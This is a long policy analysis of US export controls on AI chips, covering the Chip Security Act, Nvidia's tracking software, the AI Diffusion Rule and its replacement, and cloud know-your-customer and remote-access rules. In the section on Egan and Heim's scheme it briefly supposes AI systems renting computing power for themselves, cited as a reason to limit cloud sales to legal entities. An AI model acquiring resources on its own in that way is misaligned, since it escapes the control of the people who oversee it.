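US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have required location verification on every controlled AI chip before export. It would also have required exporters to promptly report to BIS credible information that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

The requirement soon became looser. In July 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) let on-site audits and company certifications count as security mechanisms. In March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0. That version did not require companies to install tracking technology or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding similar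 text to the annual defence bill through the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The table compares his text with Cotton's original.

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year |
| Required on exported chips | Location verification | Any mechanism that reliably detects diversion, which may be an audit, a company's attestation or a location check |
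| Record of each chip's location and user | BIS's department may keep one | BIS's department may keep one |
| Remote shutdown | Study of ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | No duty to require it |
| Monitoring of workloads | Study | Absent from the list of methods to study |
| Waiver | None | Allowed if the rules would unduly burden American competitiveness |

Both versions would therefore permit the CNAS registry without requiring it. The audits in the later version could come close to the CNAS inspections if someone outside the company chose the chips at random and checked their numbers. An attestation is weaker evidence because it relies on the owner's word. The amendment allows attestations only from companies based in the United States, their subsidiaries and others the government considers reliable. The American ones are expected to keep continuous control of the chips.

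The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) that by early November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act, but the administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the act needed from lawmakers to enter the final package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act had changed little in negotiations and would require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

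Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, summed up the aim as "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The law may not achieve that, because it allows "inventory monitoring" as an alternative. The outcome will depend largely on which mechanisms BIS accepts and whether it has the staff to act on reported problems.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia resisted the idea for a long time. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". An industry group that included Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia nonetheless introduced software that year, later known as Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring a data centre's chips. It described the software as "Opt-In" in the title of a blog post.

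On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that the software would become compulsory for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. The software reports which chips a customer has and where they are, so that BIS can audit them. Nvidia said it would also check customers' sites after delivery. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about smuggling (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

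Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips when Nvidia announced the requirement, while Epoch estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 in 2025. The requirement should extend that coverage, but it applies to neoclouds, and a distributor or shell company can divert chips without running a cloud service. On the day of the announcement, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said the Blackwell servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia.

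The software also sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. An auditor would need to compare its output with a list of the customer's purchases to notice that a chip was missing. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. The simplest penalty would be to stop supplying them, which could matter a great deal to a neocloud that wants next year's chips but very little to a company set up to make one large purchase.

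### Objections to tracking chips

Nvidia's main public objection was about security. In August 2025 it wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). This is a good argument against remote shutdown, since a stolen command could disable a hospital's or an ally's data centre. It is much weaker against a location check, which identifies a chip without giving anyone control over it.

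The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* applied the objection to location checks as well, warning that mandatory features could compromise the systems that use the chips. Any software that communicates with an outside server gives attackers a target, and the risk depends heavily on the design. Supporters can answer that the later drafts accept physical audits, which need no new software, and that chips already use cryptographic identification for commercial purposes.

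Privacy is less of a problem for location than for training records. A delay measurement shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing. But a full registry would show the US government how much computing power every foreign customer owns, which some customers and their governments may not want to share. Under the US House of Representatives amendment, officials would work out how the rules would apply in countries with data-protection or data-localisation laws. Nvidia's decision not to collect the data itself may reassure customers, but it makes diversion harder for the company to notice.

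Worries about chip tracking could cost American firms sales if foreign buyers turned to suppliers that did not track their chips. The bill's supporters expect sales to rise instead, and the US Senate version suggests that reliable checks could let the government relax export rules for trusted countries and allow larger shipments. No one has tested either prediction. For now, buyers who want the most powerful chips have few alternatives to Nvidia, and the company's decision to impose tracking on some customers suggests that it expects most of them to stay.

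Chinese officials warned Nvidia in 2025 against adding tracking features or backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. Their objection matters for chips sold lawfully in China, such as the H20 and later the H200, and the prospect of tracking gave Beijing another reason to favour domestic suppliers. But it is a poor reason to leave chips bound for Malaysia untracked, because the checks exist to keep those chips out of China. Congress could avoid much of the conflict by exempting licensed sales to China, though American officials would then be unable to track chips that might move from an approved buyer to the Chinese military.

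### Remote shutdown and training logs

Location checks have advanced furthest partly because they require the least from the chip. Remote shutdown requires a chip to respond to an outside command. Muehlhauser's emergency switch and the Future of Life Institute's firmware alerts would both have given someone outside the data centre new information or control. The simplest version of Muehlhauser's switch, a power switch not connected to the network, avoids the hacking problem but depends on the operator's cooperation, so it is useless against smugglers.

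Congress has moved away from these ideas since 2025. Cotton's bill ordered a study of workload verification and of ways to alter chips that smugglers had acquired. The June 2026 amendment mentioned neither, and it stated that none of its provisions direct the government to require a kill switch or a location feature that needs physical changes to the hardware. Shavit's logs remain a research proposal because they would need new firmware rules and a solution to the transcript problem.

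The delay affects Shavit's scheme more than the registry. BIS could register existing chips if their owners came forward. But Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack the security features his logs required, and that engineers might not be able to add them later. Every generation of chips sold without those features adds to the computing power that such inspections could never cover.

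## Country-by-country licensing and the AI Diffusion Rule

Registries and location checks apply to a chip after export. A licence requirement lets BIS question the buyer beforehand, but in October 2023 the requirement did not cover most of the countries a smuggler was likely to use. A company in Malaysia or Singapore could import any number of H100s without applying to BIS.

### Three ideas from 2023

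Grunewald and Aird suggested requiring licences for chip exports to countries from which smugglers could easily send the chips on to China. In the lighter of two versions, BIS would normally approve the sale but attach conditions. The exporter might have to inspect the buyer's premises, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and bind the buyer by contract to get a licence before reselling. In the stricter version, BIS would review each application individually and refuse the risky ones. To limit the paperwork, either version could apply only to orders above 100 or 1,000 chips.

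They had "high confidence" only in a chip registry and a larger budget for BIS, and listed the licences among four measures that deserved further study. They also thought the registry might make wider licensing unnecessary, because it would reveal smuggling early enough for exporters to tighten their own checks.

Fist and Grunewald's CNAS paper, published later that month, proposed a licensing or reporting requirement that depended on order size. It was also meant to make bulk purchases visible to BIS.

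*International Governance of Civilian AI*, published by Robert Trager and colleagues in August 2023, proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met agreed minimum standards. Member states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips. The proposal was partly modelled on civil aviation, where an international body audits national regulators and a country that fails may lose access to foreign airports. A country would qualify for chips by regulating its AI developers adequately, whether or not it was an American ally.

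### How the Diffusion Rule worked

BIS published the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, but relaxed this to different degrees for three groups of countries, as Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* explained.

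| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No quota, and generally no licence for companies based in the group |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates | Licences up to a national quota, with exceptions |
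| Bottom | China, Russia and others under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Licences that BIS would normally refuse |

The default quota for a middle-group country was 790 million TPP in total for the years 2025 to 2027. With the H100's TPP of 15,832,

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its quota, and refuse them afterwards. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls and technology security.

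A buyer in a middle-group country could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the national quota.

Large operators could apply for approval in advance and then build data centres outside the quota, if they met strict security standards. There were two programmes:

- Companies based in the top group could apply for "universal" status. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power within the group and could place no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
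- Companies based in the middle group could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time. Each could acquire the equivalent of up to 320,000 H100s there over two years.

### A buyer in the middle group

Suppose a cloud company in Kuala Lumpur, with no Chinese owners, wanted 1,500 H100s in the first year:

1,500 × 15,832 ≈ 23.7 million TPP

This order is below the exemption limit of 26.9 million TPP, so the company would need no licence. The next year it wants 10,000 more chips, or 158 million TPP, which would require a licence and use a fifth of Malaysia's quota. If other Malaysian buyers had already used most of the quota, BIS would refuse the licence, even if the company was honest.

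The company would have to qualify as an approved national operator to place a third order, for 60,000 chips, which is more than the whole national quota. It would need secure buildings, vetted staff and a supply chain that satisfied American officials. It could instead rent chips from an American cloud provider with universal status. A provider with the equivalent of a million H100s worldwide could put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than the default quota shared by all the country's ordinary buyers.

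BIS set the limits in TPP, so they would also have allowed fewer chips as chips improved. With B200s instead of H100s, 26.9 million TPP is about 750 chips, and a national quota of 790 million TPP is about 22,000.

The Diffusion Rule went well beyond the 2023 proposals. Grunewald and Aird wanted BIS to know more about sales to a few risky countries, whereas the rule rationed chips for most of the world, including many allies, and extended export controls to the weights of some advanced models. Like Trager's proposal, it made access depend on a country's standing, but the US government alone decided that standing, and a country could not reach the top group by regulating AI well.

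### Arguments for worldwide quotas

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS presented the rule as a way to build a "trusted technology ecosystem" closed to adversaries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* described it and the foundry rule issued the same week as systematically closing off China's access to advanced computing.

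The best argument for requiring licences worldwide is that smugglers can otherwise move to a country the rule doesn't cover. If BIS requires licences for exports to Malaysia, they can set up a company in the Philippines. They would gain much less by moving under a worldwide requirement.

The quotas would also have made the scheme alleged in the Supermicro indictment, the largest known case, harder to carry out. Epoch AI's figures imply that the Southeast Asian company in the indictment bought the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025, nearly three times the default quota for a whole country. From May 2025, a customer of that size would have needed approval as an operator, including inspections of its data centres, and prosecutors say this company had none.

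Small front companies would have been harder to stop, because each could buy 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Smugglers would have needed about 390 maximum-size purchases to obtain the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch thinks they brought into China by the end of 2025. Creating hundreds of plausible companies is more work than running two or three large ones, so the rule might well have reduced smuggling. But the exemption left open the shell-company method that Grunewald and Aird had modelled in 2023.

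The rule had a second purpose, unrelated to smuggling. Its geographic limits would have kept most of the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries, and operators elsewhere would have had to accept American security standards to get more chips. This could have protected model weights from theft. The rule would also have given the United States a great deal of control over who could build large data centres, which was much of what other governments disliked about it.

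### The objections

The division of the European Union was especially awkward because goods move freely between the ten member states in the top group and the 17 outside it. The European Commission responded that all member states should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. Poland hosts American troops, and Israel works closely with American intelligence, but both were in the middle group. American officials could defend these choices by citing diversion risk or weak export controls, but the governments left out of the top group still had to explain to voters and companies why Washington trusted them less than their neighbours.

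Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and said it would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would turn to China for chips they could not reliably get from the United States. Microsoft's objection carries some extra weight because the company was an obvious candidate for universal status and the quotas would have restricted many of its smaller foreign competitors.

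This probably would not have happened quickly, because Huawei could not meet demand inside China in 2025 or 2026 and had few chips to export. Middle-group countries would have got somewhat fewer Nvidia chips than they wanted, but they could not have made up much of the shortfall with Chinese ones. The objection is more persuasive over a longer period, since a government planning a data centre for the 2030s has good reason to avoid a supplier whose government may cut the buyer's quota.

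The new administration took up both complaints. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to a second tier.

BIS's capacity to run the system got less attention. Officials would have had to track quotas for well over a hundred countries and audit data centres on several continents, and the agency's budget had not grown to match. Grunewald and Aird had suggested limiting their proposed licences to large orders or risky countries to avoid overloading BIS's reviewers.

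### Eighteen months without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his officials not to enforce it. The department promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but published neither until 19 November 2026.

In the meantime, the earlier rules applied. Kirkland explained that these required licences for exports to China, to other countries in three of BIS's risk groups, and to companies anywhere with a parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The groups included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Vietnam, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia or Thailand. An exporter therefore needed a licence to send a server to Abu Dhabi but not to a Malaysian company in Johor, even though the biggest alleged diversion schemes ran through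 Southeast Asia.

To fill part of the gap, BIS published guidance on the day of the announcement. It listed 11 new warning signs of diversion, such as a customer that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and seven recommended checks on buyers. These resembled the due diligence that Grunewald and Aird had wanted, but they were not conditions of a licence. An exporter who ignored a warning sign could face penalties later if the chips ended up in China, but BIS would still not hear about the sale beforehand.

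Announcing a repeal without publishing it also caused legal confusion. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the older regulations, and lawyers could not be sure which of those parts still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted that some provisions had only written down or reinforced earlier BIS guidance. It was unclear, for example, whether the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies was still in force. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026, more than a year after announcing the repeal, that the requirement still applied wherever the subsidiary operated, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

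The administration meanwhile negotiated with individual governments, starting in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a partnership that included a large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, most of them for American companies. One year's imports would be ten times the number of H100s that the Diffusion Rule's default quota allowed over three years, and the chips would be newer.

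Actual approvals came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s each. If each counts as one B300 chip, with a TPP of 54,000,

35,000 × 54,000 = 1.89 billion TPP

Each company could therefore buy more than twice the old default quota for its whole country. That amount was still well under the 5 billion TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved national operator, so the first Gulf licences were not obviously more generous than the system they replaced. The main change was that the two governments negotiated for the licences, with no published criteria that another country could try to meet.

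The negotiations depended on the 2023 licence requirement. Exporters already needed permission to ship to the Gulf, so American officials could offer it in return for investment and security commitments. They had no such leverage over Malaysia or Singapore.

An executive order of 23 July 2025 added an export promotion programme, under which the Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers. The packages could receive government financing, but the companies still had to obey export controls. The programme was meant to win foreign customers before China did, whereas the Diffusion Rule had rested on the assumption that they would still want American chips if the United States rationed them.

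### The licence for five countries

The replacement came in the Remote Access Rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Most of the rule concerns data centres that serve Chinese customers, but it also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS said all five presented a higher than normal risk of diversion. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer pointed out in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that covered shipments to these countries would need licences for the first time.

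American companies are exempt, including foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explained that, in return, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. These reports and the licence applications should give BIS a fairly good record of new chips arriving in the five countries. That is part of what the 2023 registry would have supplied, though without the registry's random inspections.

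The hypothetical company in Kuala Lumpur would do worse under this rule at first. Holland & Knight reported that BIS had removed the exemption for small purchases, so even the order for 1,500 H100s would now need a licence. An American competitor in the same city could import the same chips without one. But the company would no longer face a national quota, so its largest order would not fail because other Malaysian firms had bought first. A similar company in Poland would not need a licence.

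BIS can add countries to the list. It also warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, a lower rank in the export-control system, or blacklisting of the companies involved. Grunewald and Aird had hoped that licensing would encourage intermediate countries to improve their enforcement, and these threats give those countries a stronger reason to do so.

In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE from groups associated with weapons-proliferation concerns to a more favourable one with Japan and South Korea (Hawkins, 2026, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*). The Emirati government and approved companies could then get many controlled goods, including AI chips, without a licence. The November rule introduced a separate licence requirement for AI chips going to the UAE, except in transactions involving only preapproved entities. BIS probably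 needed the new requirement because the July change had taken the UAE out of the groups covered by the older one. The result is close to an approved-operator programme for a single country.

Jenner's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed several possible replacements after the repeal, including a stricter worldwide system, an end to the small-purchase exemption, controls aimed at Southeast Asia, and direct deals with governments. The administration eventually combined the last three.

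### The 2023 list and the 2026 list

Grunewald and Aird rated how easily smugglers could buy chips in each country and ship them to China, and tentatively named ten countries as likely routes. By early December 2026, exporters needed licences for seven of them.

| Licence first required | Likely routes named in 2023 |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Saudi Arabia, UAE, Vietnam |
| November 2026 | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand |
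| Not required for most buyers | India, Philippines, Taiwan |

Grunewald and Aird's paper had little influence on the 2023 additions. BIS announced them less than two weeks after the paper appeared, and the paper noted that Nvidia had disclosed in August that restrictions were planned for parts of the Middle East. The four countries added in 2026 are better evidence of Grunewald and Aird's foresight. They had also expected BIS to consider restricting a whole country if several cloud companies there broke the rules. The 2026 additions came three years later, after prosecutors had brought the Supermicro case and Megaspeed had come under investigation.

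Brazil is the exception, because Grunewald and Aird rated it only "maybe", both for buying chips and for shipping them to China, and left it off their list of likely routes. BIS may have had newer or classified information, or may have expected smugglers to move there. The choice of countries was also less settled than the published rule suggests. According to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), an earlier report in The Information had included Norway and South Africa, which do not appear in the published version. Norway had been in the Diffusion Rule's top group.

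The new approach is most vulnerable to smuggling through the three countries without a general requirement. India has a large market for AI chips, and Taiwan makes and assembles much of the equipment, so large orders there attract little suspicion. If smugglers move to these countries, BIS can extend the requirement to them, but only after it notices. Requiring a licence for every country would avoid that delay, but honest buyers would have to file a great many applications.

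### Whether worldwide licensing could last

BIS stated in the November rule that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". It therefore provides no evidence on whether quotas reduce smuggling, keep large clusters in allied countries or drive customers to Huawei. Smuggling continued after the repeal, but the Diffusion Rule's supporters can't show how much of it the quotas would have stopped.

The repeal is better evidence about politics, though the rule's timing makes that evidence harder to interpret. An outgoing administration issued the rule in its last week, without legislation, and gave companies four months to comply. A president from the other party could drop it before companies had adapted their business to it. Almost any ambitious regulation would have been vulnerable in those circumstances.

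But the Trump administration kept the licence requirements for China and for the country groups added in 2023, even while it loosened what China could buy. It also kept parts of the Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster noted included a licence exception for manufacturing advanced chips and BIS's worldwide authority over AI chips made abroad with American technology, such as TSMC's. The parts it dropped included the ranking of allies and the quotas, which had drawn protests from the governments and companies whose cooperation the system needed. A later administration could have faced the same protests even if it had issued the rule earlier in its term.

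Licensing for selected countries has outlasted a change of president, so it looks more durable, but the treatment of any one country has been much less stable. The UAE was in the middle group in January 2025, negotiated a deal in May, was grouped with Japan in July 2026, and became subject to its own licence requirement in November. Companies that plan data centres years ahead may find these changes as hard to work with as a quota.

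The five-country licence could change as well. Nvidia had lobbied against the November rule, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced the rule with the unusual statement that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale took this as a sign that government departments had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

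## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

An export licence applies when someone ships a chip, but a Chinese developer can use Nvidia chips without taking delivery of them. The developer rents time on chips in another country, sends its data and code over the internet, and downloads the trained model. Regulators call this remote access, and lawyers often call the rental business infrastructure as a service.

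In 2023 the export rules did not cover renting AI chips through the cloud, and American cloud companies had no duty to verify who was using their chips. In March 2023 the Financial Times reported that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the US trade blacklist, was renting A100s. CSET pointed out that the reporting did not show whether the provider was outside China. If it was inside, the chips had probably arrived before the controls.

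CSET asked whether the United States could stop Chinese customers from renting chips they could not buy. Egan and Heim also wanted the US government to know who was training frontier models, regardless of the developer's nationality.

### CSET's two options for Chinese users

CSET analysed two controls. The broad one would apply to anyone in China who rented a chip above the October 2022 limits. The narrower one would apply to China's military, security and intelligence services, and could cover any chip, including weak ones.

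Both options relied on BIS's power over "U.S. persons", which include American citizens, American companies and anyone located in the United States. BIS can forbid them from supporting certain activities abroad, even when no controlled goods change hands. In December 2022, Congress extended this power to cover support for foreign military, security or intelligence services, but BIS had not yet used the extension when CSET published its second part in June 2023.

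One of CSET's examples shows how little this power could achieve. Suppose a French cloud company rents out chips from a data centre in Indonesia. BIS could intervene only if an American helped sell the service and knew who the customer was. The company could avoid the control by removing Americans from its China sales team. American cloud companies could not do that, so the control would mostly hurt them, as their Chinese customers moved to foreign competitors. CSET thought either control would probably fail without KYC rules, because providers did not have to find out where their customers were.

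The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for public comments on cloud access when it revised its chip limits in October 2023. CSET (2024) replied, again advising against restricting American providers' sales to Chinese customers. It was most worried about access through Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad, and BIS had just restricted chip sales to those companies. CSET thought the number of Chinese firms renting controlled chips from American companies was "likely minimal", because Chinese law made it difficult to send some data abroad and firms with military connections had their own reasons to avoid foreign data centres. It admitted, however, that public data were limited.

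CSET also said that as American chips improved, training a model abroad might become much cheaper and faster than training it in China, and more Chinese firms would then want to rent. Even then, a control could send customers to foreign providers, create a larger market for Chinese chips, and deprive Washington of information about what Chinese developers were doing.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim based their proposal on banking rules. American banks have to identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns a corporate customer, watch for unusual activity and report suspicions to the government. Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to do much the same for anyone using enough compute to train a frontier model.

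They suggested setting the trigger at the total FLOP used to train a model like GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have qualified in 2023, and regular reviews would adjust the figure as training methods improved. Above the trigger, a provider would have to:

- record the customer's registration, directors and owners, and check them against government registries;
- ask for a general account of what the compute was for, including the details of anyone the customer rented it on to;
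- monitor usage for signs that it did not match the stated purpose;
- report high-risk customers to the government and keep records of whom it had served or refused.

A customer might be high-risk if it was on a US blacklist, had strong links to a country of concern, could not explain its funding, or ordered much more compute than leading models normally needed. Egan and Heim added that providers should deal only with legal entities, partly to prevent AI systems from renting computers for themselves.

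A provider would not need to look at the customer's data or code, because its bills already record how many chips the customer used and for how long. Suppose a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days. At full speed they would perform

5,000 × 989.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 60 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

At a more realistic 40 percent of peak, the total would be about 1.0 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, so this customer would be above the trigger on the first calculation and below it on the second. Regulators could base a threshold on billing records, but they would have to specify what efficiency to assume.

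Egan and Heim argued that cloud controls could be more precise than controls on chips because a provider can cut customers off and also knows how much compute each one is using. A Chinese company buying chips, by contrast, could combine a few small purchases into a large cluster without Washington knowing. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* (Heim and Egan 2023), their December 2023 comment to BIS, repeated this argument and recommended using the advantage to keep adversaries from American compute without weakening American firms.

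Egan and Heim also wanted to require a licence for providing above-threshold compute to companies on the US blacklist. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips in China. Egan and Heim thought such a ban would make American firms lose market share and push China to rely on its own technology or rent compute elsewhere.

The banking precedent also shows how such a scheme can fail. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, but so did evasion. Customers split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, and a developer could similarly divide a project among several cloud companies. The companies could catch this by comparing records, but American competition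 law might stop them.

### The cloud rule proposed in January 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, included part of this idea. It required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The order set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, until the department chose its own technical test.

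The department published its proposal on 29 January 2024. Besides requiring the reports on training, it would have made American providers and their foreign resellers verify foreign customers' identities. The identity checks came from an earlier order against cyberattacks, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021.

The proposal would have collected basic identity information from far more foreign customers than Egan and Heim's scheme, whether or not they used AI chips. It would have produced far fewer reports on training because its reporting threshold was higher. It also left out American customers, although the executive order separately required reports from developers of very large models.

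The software industry's trade association, SIIA (2024), warned that overlapping duties could weaken American firms abroad. It was answering BIS's separate question about adding cloud services to the export rules. Regulators were already introducing several cloud rules at once, so the complaint had some basis. But none of the rules then in force gave the government a record of who was renting enough compute to train a frontier model, which is what Egan and Heim wanted.

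The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports on large training runs. Trump's 2021 order still provided a basis for identity checks, but his administration later used chip export rules to deal with Chinese customers renting computing power.

### Chinese renting in Southeast Asia

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips as the controls tightened. The National Law Review attributed much of this to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and noted that a lawful rental business gave the data centres' owners less reason to smuggle chips into China. The size of that business can't be determined from the import figures alone, because American companies were building data centres there too and some chips were diverted.

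In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal described four Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to avoid a slow data transfer over the internet. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there to train a model. If each server held eight H100s, the company had access to about 2,400 chips.

The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was getting access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. An Indonesian telecoms company had bought the servers with INF Tech as the intended customer. Megaspeed's work for Alibaba was larger.

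In May 2025, on the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence to sell chips to a foreign cloud company. This applied if the supplier knew that the company would use the chips to train models for Chinese firms and that those models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The measure resembled CSET's narrower option, but it controlled chip sales and covered fewer military uses. Ordinary commercial customers such as Alibaba could still rent computing power.

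The same guidance encouraged suppliers to look carefully at data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts would run about 7,800 H100 chips, based on the server power figure given earlier and not counting power for cooling.

Congress considered giving BIS explicit power over cloud services through the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed a version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supported the idea but argued that the next Senate version, S. 3519, defined cloud infrastructure too narrowly. According to WilmerHale, BIS had lobbied for the bill. The bill had not become law as of November 2026.

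By then, pressure for controls had been growing for months. In May, Tan (2026) argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that if the United States kept restricting China's access to frontier AI, it would eventually have to restrict cloud access as well. BIS published the Remote Access Rule six months later without waiting for Congress.

### How the data-centre control works

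The rule controls the chips in a data centre and still applies after they arrive, which solves the problem in CSET's French example. American export rules cover advanced Nvidia chips almost anywhere in the world, so BIS can regulate a French company's data centre in Indonesia even if no American works there. American-owned data centres abroad must also comply.

The control works as follows:

1. **Who is covered.** The customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts.
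2. **How much compute.** A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, such customers with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Linked data centres count as one if they share resources and workloads, even over a digital connection.
3. **What the supplier must ask.** The supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including whether anyone in the restricted countries directly or indirectly owns or controls them.
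4. **What happens without an answer.** If the data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.
5. **How BIS decides.** It reviews licence applications case by case. For direct sales of most advanced chips to Chinese companies, by contrast, it still presumes denial, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explained.
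6. **What happens later.** A data centre that imported its chips lawfully needs permission if it later starts providing restricted customers with more than the limit. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips stay where they are. Suppliers that ship without a licence must warn the recipient of this, Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) noted.

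Data centres that already provided "significant" compute to restricted customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calculated the deadline as 17 February 2027 and stressed that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant", though WilmerHale thought BIS probably meant the 12 million limit. WilmerHale also could not identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing as before. The stated penalty is that the operator may "face future export restrictions", which would matter to any company planning to buy more Nvidia chips.

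The rule extends beyond the data centre's direct customers. If a company in Tokyo rented chips in Thailand to train a model for a Chinese firm, the Thai data centre would be providing compute "for" the Chinese firm, even though that firm never logs in. The rule also covers a customer that provides finished models to Chinese companies. Operators may have to rewrite contracts to find out about such arrangements, since most have no reason to know who their customers' customers are.

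The rule has an exception for systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops and social media. The supplier must report the customer, the amount of compute and the checks it made. Katten pointed out that this exception conflicts with the rule's introduction, under which data centres serving these systems would apparently need a licence after 90 days. BIS allows the exception only if the customer uses the compute exclusively for recommendations, which may be hard to police because the same chips could train a language model at night.

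### What the limit allows

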